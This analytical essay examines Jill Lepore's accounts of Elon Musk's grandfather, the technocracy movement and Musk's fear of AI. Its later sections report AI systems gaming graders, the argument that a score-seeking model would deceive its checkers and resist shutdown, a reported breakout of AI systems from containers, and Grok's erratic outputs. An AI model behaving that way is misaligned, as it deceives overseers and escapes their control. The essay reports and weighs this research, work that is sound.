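He next joined Social Credit, a populist party founded on the theory that banks kept ordinary people short of purchasing power. Some of its leaders blamed Jewish financiers in particular. In 1945 he ran for parliament against Mackenzie King, the prime minister whose government had banned the technocrats, and came fourth with 847 votes. As the party's national chairman, he wrote to a Saskatoon newspaper in 1947 that Social Credit was "absolutely opposed to antisemitism". A local rabbi replied that Haldeman must have forgotten his own speeches. Haldeman had also defended the party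 newspaper for printing the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world.

In 1950 Haldeman moved his family to Pretoria, where he supported apartheid. Ten years later the police shot dead 69 people protesting against the pass laws at Sharpeville, and he responded with a tract on an "international conspiracy to establish a world dictatorship". He suggested that someone had staged the unrest that followed the shootings. Newspapers, broadcasters and above all university professors were carrying out "intensive mass mind conditioning", he wrote, to make people believe that the races were equal and that apartheid was immoral. The tract also called for a financial watchdog to stop government waste.

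By this time Haldeman had rejected much of what the technocrats stood for. Moore (2023), in *History of one Social Crediter*, summarizes Lepore's findings about the later pamphlets, in which Haldeman denounced a "collectivist-internationalist" conspiracy and called national health insurance an infringement of liberty. Scott's technate, by contrast, was collectivist, abolished national borders and looked after everyone's health. Musk could not have inherited both sets of beliefs in full, but Lepore's essay draws some of its parallels from the movement and others from Haldeman as he was twenty years after leaving it.

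### The parallels

A documented influence would need evidence that Musk knew of an earlier idea and used it. Without that evidence, a likeness is labelled a resemblance in the table if it is specific enough to need explaining, and a coincidence if it is not.

| The technocrats or Haldeman | Musk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shut overlapping agencies and 90 per cent of the courts | DOGE's closures and job cuts | Resemblance |
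| Put engineers in place of elected politicians | DOGE's software engineers inside government | Resemblance, but weak |
| "We don't need banks, bandits or bastards" | X.com, which was to transform banking | Coincidence |
| Haldeman's "watchdog financial agency" | DOGE | Coincidence |
| "Mass mind conditioning" | The "woke mind virus" | Resemblance |
| Numbers for members | A son named X Æ A-12 | Coincidence |

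Scott's and Musk's cuts are similar, but their purposes are opposite. Scott wanted fewer agencies because a single administration of engineers would run everything, including the economy. Musk wanted the government to do less, and Ronald Reagan, who campaigned in 1980 on abolishing the Department of Education, was a much closer model for that.

Musk's contempt for elected politics is also less obvious than the technocrats' was. They said openly that voting was pointless, whereas Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and told reporters in the Oval Office in February 2025 that unelected bureaucrats had too much power for a democracy. He may not have been sincere, since he was unelected himself. Lepore recognizes part of the difference between them, writing that Musk, unlike his forebears, has a theory of how to take power.

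Some of the parallels are coincidences. X.com was an online bank, and the technocrats wanted to get rid of banks. Almost any opposition politician might demand a watchdog on public spending, and Congress has had its own auditors since 1921. The musician Grimes explained that the A-12 in the name of her son with Musk was the couple's favourite aircraft.

*A 1930s movement wanted to merge the US, Canada and Greenland*, an article on a University of Portsmouth site, adds the technate's borders, which resemble President Trump's talk of taking over Canada and Greenland. But Musk's descent from Haldeman doesn't explain Trump's ambitions.

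Only one line of influence in Lepore's essay is documented, and it involves the investor Marc Andreessen, not Musk. Andreessen, who helped to staff DOGE, named Filippo Tommaso Marinetti among the inspirations for his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Marinetti wrote the "Futurist Manifesto" of 1909, which glorified speed and violence, and ten years later co-wrote the founding document of Mussolini's movement. Lepore sets passages from the two manifestos side by side, and they sound alike. However, Andreessen's list has dozens of names, including free-market economists.

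### "Body Snatchers" and the woke mind virus

Lepore devotes a whole episode of *X Man* to her best parallel. The episode's title, "Body Snatchers", recalls the 1956 film in which alien pods replace the people of a small town with emotionless copies. According to the summary on Pushkin's *Jill Lepore* page, she starts with Musk's reasons for buying Twitter and looks for the source of the "mind virus" in Cold War science fiction and in Haldeman's South African writings.

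Haldeman and Musk share an argument as well as a similar phrase. Each argues that media and universities have implanted a moral belief he dislikes, such as racial equality in Haldeman's case, in people who would not otherwise hold it. Anyone who thinks this way does not have to answer the other side's reasons.

This still doesn't show where Musk got the idea. Lepore's two sources are rival explanations, since a boy who had absorbed stories about alien mind control would not have needed his grandfather's tract. Later candidates include "Viruses of the Mind", an essay the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in the early 1990s, and *The Parasitic Mind*, a 2020 book about "infectious ideas" on the left by Gad Saad, a Canadian marketing professor whom Musk often praises. Saad's book is much more likely to be the source because it is recent, popular and on the same subject.

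In the episode, Lepore concedes that Musk is not responsible for Haldeman, who died when Musk was two, that many of his views differ from his grandfather's, and that he has a point about free speech. She is less careful in the *Times* essay, where she says that Musk now agrees with his grandfather on a great deal, including economic planning, and takes this as proof that he has little political imagination. The notes to The Nation's *Harvard Takes a Stand; plus Musk and the Technocrats* (2025), a podcast on which she appeared that month, go further. They state that his ideas at DOGE "seem to come from his grandfather" and call Haldeman a founder of the movement, though he joined it three years after Scott incorporated it.

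Lepore had first written about the tracts in September 2023, in the *New Yorker* article *The World According to Elon Musk's Grandfather*. In it she objected that Isaacson had passed over Haldeman's politics as merely "quirky", and drew a lesson about social media. Chris Bray furiously attacked that lesson in *Mainstream Psychosis Is the New Normal*. He took her to be claiming that antisemitic speech was rare before Twitter, and asked how she would explain *Mein Kampf*.

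Lepore's claim was narrower. In the passage Bray quotes, she says that "the writings of people like him" were very unlikely to circulate widely and are now hard to find. Moore also took her to mean typewritten pamphlets that Haldeman copied in small batches and almost nobody saw. The magazine's subheading, about what happened to "antisemitic rants before social media", did suggest the broader claim. Even the narrower claim needs qualifying, because Haldeman's party newspaper had printed the *Protocols* in the 1940s, and in the 1930s the radio priest Charles Coughlin had broadcast antisemitism to millions of Americans.

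Bray has a better point about South Africa. Lepore calls some of what Haldeman wrote "stock apartheid propaganda". If so, his obscurity did not limit the spread of these ideas, because the government was promoting them with far greater resources. This is also a problem for her later argument, since a white child in Pretoria in the 1970s could have picked up such opinions almost anywhere, not just from his grandfather.

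### How the ideas could have reached Musk

The *Times* essay suggests two ways Musk may have learned about the ideas of his grandfather, Joshua Haldeman. Musk stayed with relatives in Saskatchewan after he left South Africa in 1989, and soon afterwards his uncle Scott Haldeman wrote an article praising Joshua's "national and international stature as a political economist".

Neither route is strong evidence that technocracy influenced Musk. The article appeared in a Canadian chiropractic journal in September 1995, when Musk was 24 and already starting companies in California. He spent little time with the relatives, and the movement had almost disappeared by then. A former politician told paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, that by the 1970s the technocrats of the whole province had dwindled to "three or four guys having coffee". Lepore had to track down surviving copies of the pamphlets in university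 and private collections. Their rarity supports her point about social media, but it also makes it less likely that Musk read them.

Family talk is a more plausible channel of influence. A CBC report, reposted on Spitfire List, quotes a biographer on the many stories the young Musk heard about his grandfather and the "countless slide shows" of his travels. Haldeman had flown his family across Africa in a single-engine plane and made a dozen expeditions to find a lost city in the Kalahari. When Musk talked to Isaacson about his grandfather, he talked about these adventures and said, "He knew that real adventures involve risk." Judging by Musk's own words, Haldeman influenced his appetite for danger.

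His relatives may have passed on the politics too. Errol Musk, Elon's father, has said that his in-laws were fanatical supporters of apartheid, so the family knew what Haldeman thought, though Errol has fallen out with his son and is not the most reliable witness. In 2019 Musk himself tweeted that he was speeding up work on his Starship rocket to build "the Martian Technocracy". The tweet reads as a joke, and he may have meant only rule by technical experts in general, but it is better evidence of a connection than anything about X.com.

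Slobodian and Tarnoff's *Muskism*, published in April 2026, almost entirely avoids the problem of how Technocracy's ideas reached Musk. It looks instead to the economy of late apartheid South Africa, where Musk lived until he was 17. Slobodian and Tarnoff call that economy a "reactionary technocracy", using the word in its general sense. Under embargo, the country built its own arms industry and made petrol from coal, and its government used computers to keep track of the Black population. Slobodian and Tarnoff think this "fortress futurism" left Musk with a belief that high technology can engineer a society and a preference for self-sufficient factories closed off from the outside.

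Their account is easier to believe than Lepore's, but it also relies on resemblance. Millions of people grew up under the same embargoes, and few of them built rockets. Musk says SpaceX makes so many parts in-house because suppliers charged too much.

### Unregulated capitalism or a planned economy

Even if Musk had read every technocratic manual, he could not have carried out the programme and remained the kind of capitalist he is. The unregulated capitalism that Lepore calls Muskism depends on share prices, and Fezer's certificates would have left no shares to buy. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, objects to the technocrats because they opposed both markets and private property. By the end, neither Musk nor his grandfather wanted the "economic planning" that Lepore says they share.

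If Musk took only the technocracy movement's faith in engineers, he left out its distinctive economics. He would then share with the movement only the belief that those who know best should rule, which Plato also held.

Musk has moved closer to the technocrats since Lepore wrote the essay. Talking to the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, he predicted that money would disappear as a concept once AI and robots could supply everyone's wants, and he called energy the true currency. Scott had argued for energy accounting for much the same reason, because he thought machines were about to end scarcity. But Musk recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels in the same conversation and did not mention his grandfather. He also expects private companies, including his own, to create this abundance, whereas the technocrats thought private ownership was the obstacle to it.

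Slobodian and Tarnoff can better explain the mixture of planning and profit. In apartheid South Africa, the state planned for self-sufficiency while private owners grew rich. They see a similar bargain in Musk's career, which has depended on the state from early on. Tesla took a $465 million federal loan in 2010, and SpaceX grew on contracts from NASA and the Pentagon. On their account, Musk wants a government that cannot function without his companies, so he has no reason to want it gone.

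Defence contractors have depended on the state for decades, so such dependence does not by itself make a new kind of capitalism. Musk's companies are unusual in how far they and the state depend on each other. When Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the companies' contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to take its astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

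## What Lepore says the fear of AI is about

In 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that in building it "we are summoning the demon". He has since started a company to build it. In "The Terminator", the last episode of *X Man*, which Radio 4 broadcast on 8 April 2025, Lepore (2025) asks why a man who fears a "Terminator future", in which robots outsmart people and decide to destroy them, would make AI himself. To answer, she reviews a century of stories about robot rebellions and argues that they are never only about robots.

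### Slaves and corporations

Lepore says robot stories are partly about slavery. In the episode that Pushkin Industries and BBC Radio 4 released, the line "We mean robot slaves" comes just before the remark that robot stories are never really about robots.

Other scholars have made the same connection. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from the word for the forced labour serfs owed their lords. His artificial workers revolt and kill all but one human. In Imaginary Worlds' *Welcome Our New AI Overlords*, Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, sees European Marxism in the play, but *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Nat Turner's slave revolt in American robot stories. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, found that the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s showed white men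 regaining authority over robots "who should be their slaves". Companies promoting the idea of robots promised that the machines could not revolt. In 1930 the electrical firm Westinghouse exhibited a mechanical man with dark rubber skin and named it Rastus.

That is good evidence of what frightened Americans in 1930, but it only partly fits Musk's fear. In a passage from a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, quoted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang pointed out that Musk was not necessarily worried about a malicious computer like the one in *The Terminator*. Musk's example was a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, destroying the civilization in its way. The machine does this by following its orders too well, not by rebelling against a master.

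The episode borrows Chiang's explanation of the strawberry-picker. People who have gained a lot of money and power like to credit their intelligence, so they assume that anything intelligent will behave as they did. When Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it therefore imagines capitalism without limits. Chiang's essay adds that machines without remorse or insight already exist, and that "we just call them corporations", as quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*. Lepore repeated the argument to Scientific American in August 2026, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a robot that kills everyone to make more paper clips. She said that a company that destroys a wetland for its raw materials is already the robot in the story.

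This is sharp satire, but it doesn't hold up well as psychology. If ruthless capitalists feared AI because they saw themselves in it, the most committed capitalists should be among the most afraid. Yet Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea of a machine takeover as superstition in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", and Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. Some of the most frightened people are academics who have never run a large company.

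### Musk's own reasons

Musk mostly says AI is coming whether he builds it or not. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he thought Google was far ahead and careless about safety. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later fell out with the company. In March 2023 he incorporated a rival, xAI, and that month he also signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest projects for six months. He said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realized he could be either a spectator or a participant.

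On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Musk gave more reasons to want AI. He said the United States was "1000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, because nothing else could solve the national debt. He also called Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, an "infinite money glitch", because robots can build more robots. Neither is a reason to think AI is safe, and they fit Lepore's view of him as a man who sells products by promising to save everyone.

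Musk doubts that people can stay in charge of an AI much more intelligent than they are. He hopes instead to give it good values, above all a love of truth, and he thinks that an AI curious about the universe would keep humanity around because people are interesting. But being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment, since biologists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. Lepore claims that Musk takes warnings for instructions, but he did take Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a warning. In the story, a spaceship's computer has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from its crew, and it turns on them. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie, which is close to Clarke's own explanation of what went wrong.

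Lepore could find better support in xAI's main product, the chatbot Grok. The company announced it in November 2023 as an AI modelled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Douglas Adams book that jokes about a computer that answers "forty-two". Grok was meant to answer almost anything and even to suggest what to ask.

A person can consistently fear a technology and build it if they believe that somebody will build it anyway and that they would do it more carefully. They can also want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. Axios reported in December 2026, in "AI leaders beg", that Musk had backed a call for a slowdown that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made in September. But Musk's solution keeps making his problem worse. He helped to start OpenAI as a check on Google, then started xAI as a check on OpenAI, and each time the race gained another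 competitor.

Kavenna, reviewing Lepore's 2026 book in *Literary Review*, picks out two old assumptions that Lepore thinks lie behind rule by machines. One is that machines determine the course of history. Musk's main reason for building AI depends on that assumption, and Lepore rejects it. "It's not foreordained," she says in Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. She needs to show that governments could stop the race to build AI, which is hard when several countries are in it, but Musk has not shown that they couldn't.

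One of Musk's remarks doesn't fit the picture of him as either a careful builder or a frightened capitalist. At the launch of a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said he thought AI would probably turn out well, and that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

### Who gave the machines their power

*The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which came out in August 2026, moves from Musk's fears to the political order that he and others are building. Introducing her interview with Lepore for Scientific American, Brianne Kane wrote that Lepore was interested in how the robots got so much power and "who gave it to them", which robot stories skip. Kane's wording is a little unfair to the stories, since some do address this. In *R.U.R.*, a company sells robots to governments, which use them as soldiers. In the second *Terminator* film, the heroes find the engineer whose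 work will lead to the killer machines and persuade him to help destroy that work.

Lepore defines the artificial state as both a fantasy of a world after human beings and a thing under construction, in which people no longer consent to their government and live instead under "machines owned by corporations, owned by people who we did not elect". She thinks computing tools can help a modern state to work. American officials have counted the census with tabulating machines since the late nineteenth century and issued Social Security numbers since the 1930s. She objects to what has happened since the start of this century, and she blames the libertarianism coming out of Silicon Valley. An early statement of it, "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", went viral in 1996 and announced that there would be no laws online. In her account, that attitude shaped the internet and then social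 media and AI, and the lawlessness is now giving way to control by a few companies.

Lepore told the journalist Chris Hedges that machines gained their power largely "by accident and happenstance" over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but that in this century a small number of men who run huge corporations have deliberately set out to replace liberal democracy with their own rule. She thinks the most complete part of the artificial state is the set of private platforms that has replaced the public sphere. She also blames ordinary citizens, telling Harvard FAS that something in a person's commitment to democracy dies on the day they tweet about politics but don't go to the polling station.

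*The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (Hedges, 2026) introduces the interview with the claim that the greatest risk is the capitalists behind the technology, not the technology itself. Lepore's opening answer is more modest. She says that hers is "really not a book specifically about AI" but a long history of fantasies of rule by machine. Hedges had begun by describing an incident in July 2026 in which, by his account, more than 1,000 AI systems broke out of their containers and attacked other computers. He then asked about the people who wield AI, and Lepore talked about them rather than the incident.

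Lepore's favourite story in the book suits this argument better than *The Terminator*. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells while a vast machine supplies everything they need. The Machine breaks down rather than rebelling, and they have forgotten how to live without it. Lepore says that everybody dies, although Forster leaves some people alive on the surface. Her argument draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous.

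Reviewers have mostly admired the book's stories but doubted its explanations. According to Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), Lepore carefully describes the good that AI does but judges the political effects of recent technology "almost wholly malign". Business Standard (2026) highlights her comparison between the divine right of kings and the new rule by algorithm, in which machines rather than gods are supposed to know what people cannot, and mentions that Musk gave himself the title Technoking at Tesla. A less convinced critic excerpted in Book Marks' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* calls the book "selective narrative history" that neglects the institutional questions it raises.

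That criticism is fair, because only part of Lepore's definition is easy to support. Private companies do own the places where most political argument now happens, and Musk's purchase of Twitter showed that one man can buy such a place and change its rules. But this doesn't show that machines are replacing government by consent, which is a much harder claim to support. Lepore's best evidence of the artificial state's "fall" is that voters of both parties have been removing local officials who approved data centres, which they could not do if consent no longer mattered.

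### What the researchers are afraid of

Researchers who fear an AI takeover base their argument on how companies make AI systems, not on novels. Engineers train a chatbot's behaviour rather than writing it out line by line. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so if a model can score well by merely looking helpful or by exploiting a grading mistake, training strengthens that behaviour too.

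Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both remarks in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell".

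"Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested part of this worry. It is normally hard to tell whether a model is trying to help its users or to please its grader, because both aims lead to the same behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which it chose. The later versions chose the behaviour favoured by the grader more often.

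The result is narrow because it comes from one run of one model, without the safety training that companies normally add, and siding with a grader is very different from seizing power. The argument for takeover needs further steps. A model that pursues a high score has a reason to deceive the people who check its work, and a sufficiently capable one has a reason to take control of the checking, or at least to prevent anyone from switching it off. Informed people disagree about whether models will generalize in this way and whether their developers would notice in time.

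Even so, the experiment is a problem for the argument Lepore takes from Chiang. She told Scientific American that there is "no particular reason to think that actual robots would act this way", except that the people who run corporations are programming them. But nobody programmed o3 to prefer its grader. That preference developed during training, and it might have developed just as well if a university had trained the model.

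Chiang's comparison with corporations supports the researchers' argument. A company is made up of people with consciences and has to obey laws, but pursuing a crude measure such as quarterly profit can still lead it to do things that hardly any of its employees would choose. This suggests that a system can be dangerous because it is very good at pursuing the wrong target, even if it has no malice or anything like a slave's grievance. An AI might have the same fault with fewer restraints.

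### Where a fear comes from and whether it is true

Musk's fear of AI could be correct even if Lepore is right that he has it because he read about robot revolts as a boy or because he sees his own ambition in AI. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might make such a weapon possible, then tried to keep the idea secret. A sceptic could have correctly told him that his fear came from science fiction, but that would not have helped him judge the danger.

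Explaining where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it. If Musk's alarm comes only from films and temperament, then the alarm of such a clever man isn't evidence about AI, and a government shouldn't act on his word. But the o3 result would be the same if Musk had never read a novel. To cast doubt on that kind of evidence, Lepore would have to show that stories had distorted how the researchers designed or interpreted their tests. This is conceivable, since AI researchers read science fiction too, but showing it would require a history of laboratories, and The Evening Rocket is a history of billionaires.

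Her history is more useful for working out who benefits from a story. Companies in the 1930s sold robots by promising that they would never rebel, while Musk sells his AI partly by warning that other people's might. Alarm, like reassurance, can serve a company's interests, especially if the lesson is that only the responsible firm should be allowed to build AI. But self-interest doesn't explain everyone's worry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers.

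Lepore is also right that the takeover story tends to leave out who owns the machines in the meantime, who loses work to them and who lives beside the data centre, because it puts all humans on the same side against the machines.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of the people who control it compete for attention, but both can apply to the same system. Both applied to Grok in 2025, when xAI had too little control over the chatbot and Musk, the company's owner, had too much influence on it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler. xAI had not intended this and apologized. Days later, users noticed that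 a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration.

The literary critic Walter Cummins brings the two worries together in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore*, his review of Lepore's book. He asks whether anyone could hold huge networks of AI to something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He then asks whether, even if someone could, people would still submit to the machines because the machines controlled information. An AI that reliably did whatever its owner wanted would remove much of Christiano's worry, but it could make the second question more urgent, because it would give its owner more power than any of the technocrats hoped for.

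The remedies sometimes conflict. Giving everyone the most powerful models would weaken the few companies that Lepore fears, but nobody could then recall a dangerous model. Restricting the work to a handful of closely guarded laboratories would make it easier to watch but would concentrate power even further. Other measures, such as outside testing and a public authority that can refuse permission, help with both problems. According to Hedges's introduction, Lepore wants something like this, since she warns against letting technology companies manage such a risky technology without public oversight. Her book does not develop the idea. One of the critics in Book Marks says it ends by urging readers to "unplug" and connect with nature and animals, which the critic thinks is no doubt a good idea but only a first step.
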